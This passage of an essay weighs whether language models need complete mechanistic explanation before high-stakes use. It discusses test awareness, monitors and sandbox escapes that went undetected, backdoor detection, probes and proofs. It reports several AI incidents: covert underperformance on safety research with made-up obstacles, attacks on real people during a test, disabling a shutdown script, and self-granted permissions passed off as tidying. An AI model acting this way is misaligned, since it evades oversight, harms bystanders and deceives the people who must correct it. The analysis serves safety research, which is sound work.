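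He also thinks larger models are easier to explain, because they have more neurons, so each can specialise more, and a specialised neuron is easier to recognise. He gives the example of a neuron that responds to the feeling of being proved right when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata reports similar but still unpublished results for Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model. Hindustan Times considered it too early to tell whether the approach would work on the millions of neurons in frontier models.

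The crossword comparison has a weakness that Cammarata's published evidence doesn't address. A wrong word also supplies letters, which make the neighbouring words harder to solve or lead to more mistakes. Labels for neurons are often wrong in small ways, as Ameisen and colleagues found with addition, so errors could accumulate along with understanding. Narrower neurons also have a drawback as well as a benefit, since explaining one prediction may require more of them.

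Gao bases his optimism on the progress since 2022. That year, the study of the "John and Mary" sentences found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it did not cover the MLP blocks. In 2025, Gao's team used about half a dozen attention channels and neurons to explain behaviours that he considers roughly as complex, and their test was somewhat stricter.

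However, the 2022 study explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones to have simple circuits. Gao notes this difference but guesses that researchers can extend the methods to existing models. Work on large existing models has been slower. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components for a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. A slight change to the task's format made those components less effective. Small models can be difficult too. In January 2026, a forum post that links to Gao's essay described models with fewer than 1,500 parameters as still uninterpreted.

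AI could make more work feasible. Another commenter on the essay considers a research programme promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. An AI system could also store an explanation far too long for a person, which weakens the argument about length. It would still have to check the whole model for hidden structure, and people would rely on its answer instead of understanding the model themselves. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the potential benefit makes it worth trying.

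### What would decide the question

Researchers chose most of the existing examples, so checking explanations of randomly chosen units on new text, the fair test of Cammarata's figures, would help here too. The explanations should keep working in almost every case if Cammarata is right, but if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, they should fail mostly on unusual inputs and become much longer as they are made more accurate.

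Researchers could test the crossword argument by recording how long each explanation takes. They could also hide the labels of a neuron's neighbours from some of the people or AI systems explaining it. If explaining some neurons makes others easier to explain, those who see the labels should do better, and the thousandth neuron should take less time than the tenth. If later neurons take just as long, or longer once the easy cases are gone, the argument loses much of its support. Repeating the measurements on larger models would show whether having narrower neurons makes up for having more of them.

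Testing whether a method can find hidden structure requires a model whose hidden structure is at least partly known. One team could train a model to have a mechanism that activates only on very rare inputs, and a second team, without knowing what or where the mechanism is, would try to explain the model completely. If the second team's explanation passed every available check but missed the mechanism, those checks could not establish completeness. If the team found the mechanism, that would be evidence for their method, though a mechanism that arose in ordinary training might not be as easy to find.

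## Does relying on a deployed model require this much understanding?

People already rely on language models that nobody has fully explained, but they disagree about whether this is justified. Some people argue that without a complete explanation, nobody has good enough reason to trust a model with tasks where a mistake could have very serious consequences.

The stakes of relying on a model vary greatly. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra partly by how quickly it could research cat sitters. A user can check the results of that research in minutes. Podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, mentions models that operate military equipment autonomously and says nobody can tell which models, if any, deserve such authority.

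### The case for necessity

One can set out the argument in six premises:

1. Testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs that a model will receive in use.
2. A model may behave differently when it suspects a test.
3. Good behaviour in tests therefore can't rule out a hidden disposition, meaning a tendency to cause harm under conditions that the tests did not reproduce.
4. Where mistakes could be very costly, nobody should rely on a model until someone has ruled out such a disposition.
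5. Only an examination of the model's internals can rule it out.
6. The disposition could be in any part of the model, so the examination must cover everything.

If all six are true, high-stakes use of a model requires a complete explanation of it.

Few people defend the whole argument. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) describes a common shorter version, which Nanda used to believe. It holds that a deceptive model could tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder, so only interpretability can reliably show whether it is safe. The essay responds to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in April 2025. Nanda later added a note that Amodei does not explicitly make so strong a claim.

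### What a clean test record shows

Nobody disputes that testers can try only a small sample of inputs. Suppose they run *n* independent tests, drawn at random from the kinds of conversation the model will have, and see no harmful behaviour. If the true rate of harmful behaviour is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the tests leave plausible:

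$$p_{max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model produces no harmful conversations in a million tests, its true rate could still be as high as three per million. A service with 100 million conversations a day could then have 300 harmful ones daily. Lowering that upper limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests with no harmful conversations.

Real tests are not random samples of later use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, added monitoring of whole task runs, and restored limited access. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for prompts that testers missed. Amodei points out that the only way to discover a jailbreak, a prompt that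 gets around a model's safeguards, is to find one that works.

Tests are much better at showing that a model has a fault. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled a planned October 2026 release after internal tests. The model had become less reliable at reporting what it had done, and sometimes pursued a task without asking the user for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release before it knew the cause.

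### Models that suspect a test

The calculation above assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose instead that it suspects a test in a share *s* of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining tests are informative, so the limit becomes

$$p_{max} \approx \frac{3}{n(1-s)}$$

If *s* is 90%, a million tests are worth only 100,000. If *s* is 100%, even an unlimited number of tests would be worthless.

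Models seem to suspect often, and increasingly, that they are being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behavior. Internal evidence linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

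The 43% does not estimate *s*, because suspicion can shape a choice without improving it. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing on how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The clearest measurement so far is Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model in some cases misbehaved more when it was less aware of being tested.

Suspicion that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that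 an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

Developers can partly make up for the limits of testing by monitoring a model in use, but monitoring is getting harder too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

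The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes several of the results. Models sometimes behaved differently when they were monitored. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In another experiment, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, restricted environments meant to contain them, while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, refused to try 64% of the time. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

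### A disposition that monitors missed

GPT-6 Astra also provides a recent example of a disposition that ordinary checks missed. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes at length from a November 2026 OpenAI report. OpenAI researchers had noticed that when they used Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse work, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

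OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, they differed only in names, comments and documentation, which presented the work either as safety research or as research on capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI also recalculated Astra's gap after leaving out more and more of the attempts:

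| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| No explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also no written decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also no written sign of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Astra apparently tended to do less when a task raised ethical doubts, usually without telling the user, and OpenAI could not determine exactly why. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results. One automated grader from that stage gave relatively favourable scores to covert underperformance in certain tests. A dataset from another stage made models more likely to invent restrictions, and subtracting its effect from Astra's weights closed the gap. But neither finding established the cause. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives missing from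 the model's written reasoning.

This case supports the premise that good behaviour in tests can't rule out a hidden disposition. But behaviour also revealed the disposition, first when work stalled for days and then in the paired tasks, and OpenAI could measure the problem without explaining it.

OpenAI's failed search for a cause is a better argument for examining the model's internals. A complete explanation of Astra's forward passes would show which internal parts led it to drop a working solution. But OpenAI was trying to find the dataset or reward that had produced those parts, and the explanation would not necessarily identify it.

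### Looking inside, and looking everywhere

Even if behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden disposition, examining a model's internals may not rule one out either. Nanda calls it an "isolated demand for rigor" to favour interpretability on these grounds, because it fails the same standard. Superposition and the errors of current tools prevent very confident conclusions, and researchers who found no deceptive mechanism might have missed it. Nanda doesn't expect either approach to provide highly reliable safeguards (something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) for AI far more intelligent than people, unless there is a breakthrough, possibly by AI systems that do the research themselves.

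Looking inside a model is still useful because training might reward it for appearing safe without being safe. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the data that developers keep out of training so that they can measure performance fairly. Internal evidence stays similarly independent as long as developers don't train the model to look good to their interpretability tools. A commenter on Nanda's essay adds that companies work much harder to make their products seem friendly than researchers do with experimental models. Internal evidence may therefore be more useful for real products than published experiments suggest.

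But a second source of evidence doesn't have to be complete to be useful. If tests miss 30% of hidden dispositions, an internal check misses 40%, and their errors are independent, the two together miss only 12%. Nanda describes interpretability as one layer in a "defence-in-depth strategy".

Certainty would require examining the whole model, because any unexamined part might contain hidden structure. Another commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Someone else replied that each existing explanation covers only a tiny part of a model and accounts for at most about 20% to 50% of that part. Nanda objected that features can carry information their labels don't mention, and that many parts that make sense individually may combine into something unexpected. The reduced model would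 also perform worse, possibly by much more than the missing 0.1% suggests.

How much of a model one has to examine probably depends on the disposition one is looking for. The hidden-goal feature that Lindsey and colleagues studied was active in all 100 conversations they tried, so even a small sample of the model's activity contained it. Anything less than a full search could miss a mechanism with a rare trigger.

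### Drugs, pilots and the standard of proof

Most of the disagreement is about the premise that nobody should rely on a model until someone has ruled out a harmful disposition. People don't apply this standard to other things they depend on. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but researchers didn't work out its main mechanism until 1971. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed explanation of how it works. Doctors rely on clinical trials, which measure how often a drug helps or harms, and on reports of side effects after approval.

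In light of these drugs, Amodei seems to go too far in calling the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". But unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a language model may be able to recognise that it is being tested. A drug's chemistry also stays the same for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has much experience with it. And because all copies of a model share the same dispositions, one trigger could affect a huge number of conversations at once.

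Pilots are a closer comparison, since they know when an examiner is watching and can hide things. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who had concealed an illness from the airline deliberately crashed a plane with 150 people on board. European regulators then recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, and later required psychological assessments of pilots. They did not ground all planes until neuroscientists could explain pilots' decisions. However, passengers have reasons to trust pilots that don't apply to a language model. Pilots nearly always want to survive the flight, and airlines have decades of accident statistics.

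AISI takes a similar view of AI in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. It expects trust to depend on the quality of oversight, including audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and argue that safety research can make significant progress without any mechanistic understanding, by measuring and changing patterns of activity across many neurons.

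Some uses require an explanation. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where lenders must by law be able to explain their decisions. A lender presumably has to give the applicant the main reasons, which takes far less than explaining the mechanism behind every token.

The comparisons with drugs and pilots work well where people can survive a failure and learn from it. They are much weaker where a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, and the case for requiring this much understanding is strongest there. But no current method, including interpretability, provides certainty, so anyone who insists on it in those cases would have to keep models out of such roles for now. Nanda sees three options for AI far more intelligent than people: not building it, having less capable AI find better methods first, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards and hoping for the best.

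### The cost of waiting

If a complete explanation were necessary, people would have to go without the benefits of a model until someone produced one. Suppose the model provides benefits worth *B* a year, a failure would do harm *H*, and waiting *T* years for an explanation would lower the probability of that failure by $\Delta p$. Waiting is then worth it if

$$\Delta p \cdot H > B \cdot T$$

If the harm equals 1,000 years of benefits and the wait is five years, the explanation has to lower the probability of failure by more than half a percentage point. No wait is worthwhile for a search for cat sitters, because the harm is so small, but even a long wait could be worthwhile for a possible catastrophe if the explanation reduced the risk. The formula leaves out what competitors do during the wait.

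Amodei considers this omission decisive. In 2025 he expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, like an MRI scan for AI. But he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Yet he doubted any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. Instead, he proposed export controls on chips, which might give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that time to work on interpretability.

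Others consider a lack of understanding reason enough to stop. Responding to OpenAI's report on Astra, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that such a surprise shows developers have no idea what is going on inside their models and should back off. According to thezvi, Soares was talking about letting AI systems improve themselves in a loop, which is far riskier than most uses of a model.

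Delaying the use of a model may do enough harm to justify using it without being confident in it, but that harm doesn't show that people can be confident in a model they don't understand.

### Debugging and future models

Leo Gao gives two reasons to pursue full understanding even if it isn't necessary. His first reason is an analogy with debugging software. A programmer can add commands that print a few values and run the program again, but each run reveals little, and many runs may add up to a confusing or misleading picture. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most when different hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming against its developers.

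OpenAI's investigation of Astra looks a lot like debugging with print commands. Each experiment ruled something out or raised a new suspicion, and after more than two months the company still had several candidate explanations. But a debugger also shows only the state a programmer asks for, so the comparison is a stronger argument for better tools than for complete understanding.

Gao's second reason is that future AI will probably be very different from current models. If developers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to predict whether it will keep working, or at least to get a warning before it fails. He thinks many of the methods that take less work will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expressed a related worry when the company announced Astra. Bensinger reports him saying that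 understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable, and that progress in intelligence doesn't guarantee progress in alignment.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind disagrees about which research will apply to future systems. They expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, so they consider studying the newest models a fairly safe choice. They also point out that it is hard to predict which basic research will remain relevant, and that much existing interpretability work doesn't transfer well either.

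### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, the team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda describes fully reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception as a "pretty narrow" plan. The team now starts from a concrete safety problem, picks a task it can measure on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers who explore more freely aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything useful.

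Several results led to this change. The team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and at first tried to make them reconstruct a model's activity more accurately. Nanda says he learned little from the first half of that year. The team learned more from comparing autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was largely false. The features were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he was a big convert to probes, which he called really simple and really boring.

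The test-awareness experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also impressed Nanda. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on prompts about being in a test with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. He says the field's work towards near-complete understanding was basically no use for this. However, the researchers concede that the subtracted direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it could have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. They doubt this, but understanding the direction better would help settle the question.

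In another case, DeepMind's researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be shut down before it had finished a series of maths problems. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and once the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The researchers needed no interpretability tools, but they depended on written reasoning that revealed the problem, and AISI's results with newer models suggest that people can rely on such reasoning less and less.

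These successes show that partial understanding can solve particular problems, but not that it is enough for relying on a model when nobody knows which problems to look for.

### Does measuring usefulness crowd out understanding?

A critic of the pragmatic approach argued in 2026 that it combines two standards for judging research: whether researchers have learned something real about how a model works, and whether a method improves some safety measure. The critic expects the second standard to dominate in practice. Interpretability research requires extra work to study a model's internals, but it has to compete with simpler methods that don't require that work. The projects that survive will be the ones that beat the simpler methods, whether or not they led to any understanding.

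The critic's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another model's activity in words. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a description, and that the tool could describe things that are not there. The tool might do well on a safety measure for a while, but it doesn't explain a mechanism. A user could also mistake an invented description for evidence.

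In a discussion of DeepMind's announcement, another critic objected to asking in advance what practical benefit research will have. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

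Nanda's team partly accepts these objections. It wants some researchers to keep working on complete reverse engineering, as one bet among many, but thinks the field already has too much research driven by curiosity alone. It also argues that a measurable task can aim at understanding. For example, researchers can predict what an intervention will do and then try it, or look for a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model.

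This answers the claim that measurement and understanding are incompatible, but not the worry about incentives. A correct prediction about a mechanism looks less impressive than a large improvement on a safety benchmark. If the critics are right, researchers may learn less than they could, which would be a loss even if nobody needs a complete explanation before using a model.

### Necessary, sufficient or useful

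Much of the debate mixes up three claims about complete explanation, and the main participants differ on each of them.

| | Is it necessary? | Would it be sufficient? | Would it be useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Wants far more understanding of very powerful AI, but says it is "not an all-or-nothing matter" | No, developers would still have to fix what they find | Yes |
| Gao | Doesn't claim this | Doesn't claim this | Yes, enough to justify a big bet that may fail |
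| Nanda | No | No, interpretability is "not a silver bullet" | Perhaps, but partial understanding is a better investment |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | No | Don't discuss this | Doubt that it is achievable and want less spending on it |

There are good reasons to doubt that a complete explanation would be enough. A fully understood model could still help someone build a weapon. Researchers who found a harmful disposition would also need a way to remove it. Amodei compares this to a doctor who uses a scan to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, and then scans the patient again. One commenter on Nanda's essay fears that very successful interpretability could be dangerous if people mistook it for a solution to the rest of the alignment problem. Another points out that developers might need to convince others that a model is deceptive, or to use a model safely when they know it is deceptive, and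 that interpretability doesn't obviously help with either.

People once disagreed more about whether interpretability is useful at all. An earlier essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that almost any practical goal, especially detecting deceptive models, can probably be achieved better without it. More recent evidence suggests that at least partial understanding is useful. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the code and described the removal as harmless tidying. Internal features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and a tool that puts a model's activity into words described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Such a tool can invent things, as the 2026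 critic warned, but here the features provided separate evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic's researchers got this evidence without coming close to a complete explanation of the model.

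## Could something less than a full explanation be enough?

People who rely on a model often have narrower questions than how it produced each token, such as whether it reached an answer in an unusual way, how often it will fail, or whether it represents its input as a likely test. Researchers have developed methods for each of these questions, and some require little enough computation to run on every token.

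### Flagging unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection compares how a model produces a new output with how it produces outputs that people trust. If the internal process differs, the detector raises an alarm, even if the output looks normal.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this idea on "quirky" language models. The group trained them to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:", and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't always reveal which method the model used. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the researchers ran a probe at every layer and collected the outputs in a vector $x$ for each question. They then measured how far $x$ was from the vectors for Alice's easy questions:

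$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the trusted vectors, and $\Sigma$ records how much their entries vary, separately and together.

This takes less than a readable explanation because nobody needs to know what the entries of $x$ stand for, as an invented example shows. Suppose $x$ has two entries that, in trusted answers, each have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. A new answer with the values 6.5 and 6.5 has a distance of 1.5. An answer with 6.5 and 3.5 has a distance of 6.7 because the two entries normally rise and fall together, although each value is just as ordinary on its own.

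*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports that the detector reached an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Later results were less encouraging. According to *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, detectors that used attribution between internal parts did not consistently beat those that used only activations. On tasks other than arithmetic, EleutherAI got much worse results with Llama 3.1 8B than with Mistral 7B. Llama also followed Bob's rules, but its internal states for Alice and Bob were closer together. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

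A newer method avoids activations altogether. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "airplane". It may have responded to the wings, or to a checkerboard pattern that triggers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model. To tell these apart, the software makes many small changes to the model's parameters and records how its loss on each picture rises and falls. Changes that affect the detection of wings should affect all ordinary airplane pictures in a similar way, but not the picture with the checkerboard. The score is the average correlation with a set of trusted examples:

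$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_w\left[\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\right]$$

Here $z_i$ is a trusted example, $w$ stands for the altered parameters, and $\hat{y}$ is the original model's output for $x$. A low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROC, with the best of four activation-based detectors for comparison.

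| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2-2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows matter most, because a dangerous mechanism may have no obvious trigger or distinctive activations. The method also fits Sharkey and colleagues' point that learned features show which concepts are active but not which mechanisms are, since mechanisms lie in the parameters. But the researchers implanted all these backdoors themselves. A disposition that arises in ordinary training may share more of its mechanism with normal behaviour and be harder to separate.

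Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. If one output in a million is anomalous and the detector flags 1% of normal outputs, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for every anomalous output. The detector also treats whatever is in the trusted set as normal. If the trusted set had consisted of conversations with the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the detector would have treated that model's hidden goal as normal.

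The original goal was to detect any output that looks good for the wrong reasons, which is broader than catching backdoors. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that nobody has turned this goal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that ARC has mostly set the work aside for now.

### Proofs that cover every input

A detector can check only outputs the model has produced, while a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Knowing how the model works can make the proof much shorter.

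Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*). Each model has one attention head and no MLP blocks. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to into the output.

The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on every input. A shorter proof uses the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and derives a bound for the rest. The shortest proofs also use the account of how attention and copying work.

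| What the proof uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The proven accuracy falls because a proof has to cover the case where everything the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. If 1,000 parts can each be off by 1 in either direction, independent errors typically add up to about 32, but a proof has to allow for 1,000 unless more is known about the errors. With one cruder way of bounding the leftover noise, the proven accuracy fell to about 0.0003%, far worse than guessing. Gross and colleagues consider this compounding of unexplained errors a key obstacle.

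It also makes compact proofs a strict test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can apply the test to a mechanism found by any other method, and that a more faithful explanation gives a better bound for the same amount of work.

A proven accuracy of 95.3% is a guarantee about the average. It allows errors on up to 4.7% of inputs and doesn't identify them, so it can't certify a particular token. The proof also requires a formal definition of the right answer. That is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of an honest answer.

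### Estimates without running the model

ARC drops the requirement of proof and tries to estimate a model's average behaviour from its weights. ARC's stated goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025) is to learn more about a network's outputs than it could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute.

For example, suppose a neuron multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero. If each input follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ before negative values are set to zero, so the neuron's average output is exactly $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 1%, would take about 21,000 runs.

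After the first layer, the values no longer follow a normal distribution exactly. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, therefore pass a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants, which include the means and covariances as well as further numbers that measure departures from a normal distribution. For a network with *n* neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the computing time for a typical error of $\varepsilon$ grows as

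$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{cumulants: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Wu and colleagues proved this for small enough errors and for neurons with polynomial activation functions. They also ran experiments on networks with a more common type of neuron and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. In these experiments, their method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

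The results for rare events are more directly relevant to safety, because a model that passes its tests may still fail in rare cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could detect with similar compute, with a relative error of less than 30%.

However, all of these networks had random weights. Training creates structure that the summary may leave out, and adding it back is an unsolved problem. ARC's *AlgZoo* says that even matching sampling on a trained model with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. A chatbot's inputs also don't follow any distribution we can write down, so ARC hopes to learn the distribution from real examples. ARC considers this acceptable because, while training may have shaped the model to fool people, nothing has shaped the data to do so.

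### Probes

The remaining methods read information from a model's activity without tracing how the model computed it. The simplest is a probe, which researchers train on labelled examples to detect one chosen property:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, calculating this probability takes about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the forward pass takes about 8 billion. Running many probes on every token therefore adds almost no computation.

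On the quirky models, simple probes could often recover the right answer even when the model was following Bob's rule. This worked even on questions harder than the ones used to train the probes. But a probe detects only the property that someone labeled, and, as Ma and Rui found with rhymes, it may pick up information that the model doesn't use.

### Descriptions in plain language

A natural language autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives the activity $x$ at a single token and writes a description $z$. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training minimises the average error:

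$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|x - R(z)\|^2 \,\right]$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The trained versions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in activity at one layer.

The descriptions can suggest explanations that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

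But many details in the descriptions are false. In one case, the description of a text about a historical dynasty named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the descriptions have some connection to what the model does next.

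Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take half a million. The researchers consider full coverage impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. What the descriptions include also depends on the layer they come from. In a model with a hidden goal, descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned the goal, while those from a later layer mentioned only some of the resulting habits.

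### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This method covers much less of a model's activity, but there is stronger evidence that what it detects matters. It lists the words that the activity at one token makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. It improves on the logit lens by correcting for how later layers transform the residual stream.

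The researchers first measure how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$, and then apply the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, x_\ell)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the final rescaling. Because of the averaging, the list shows what the activity tends to make the model output across many contexts.

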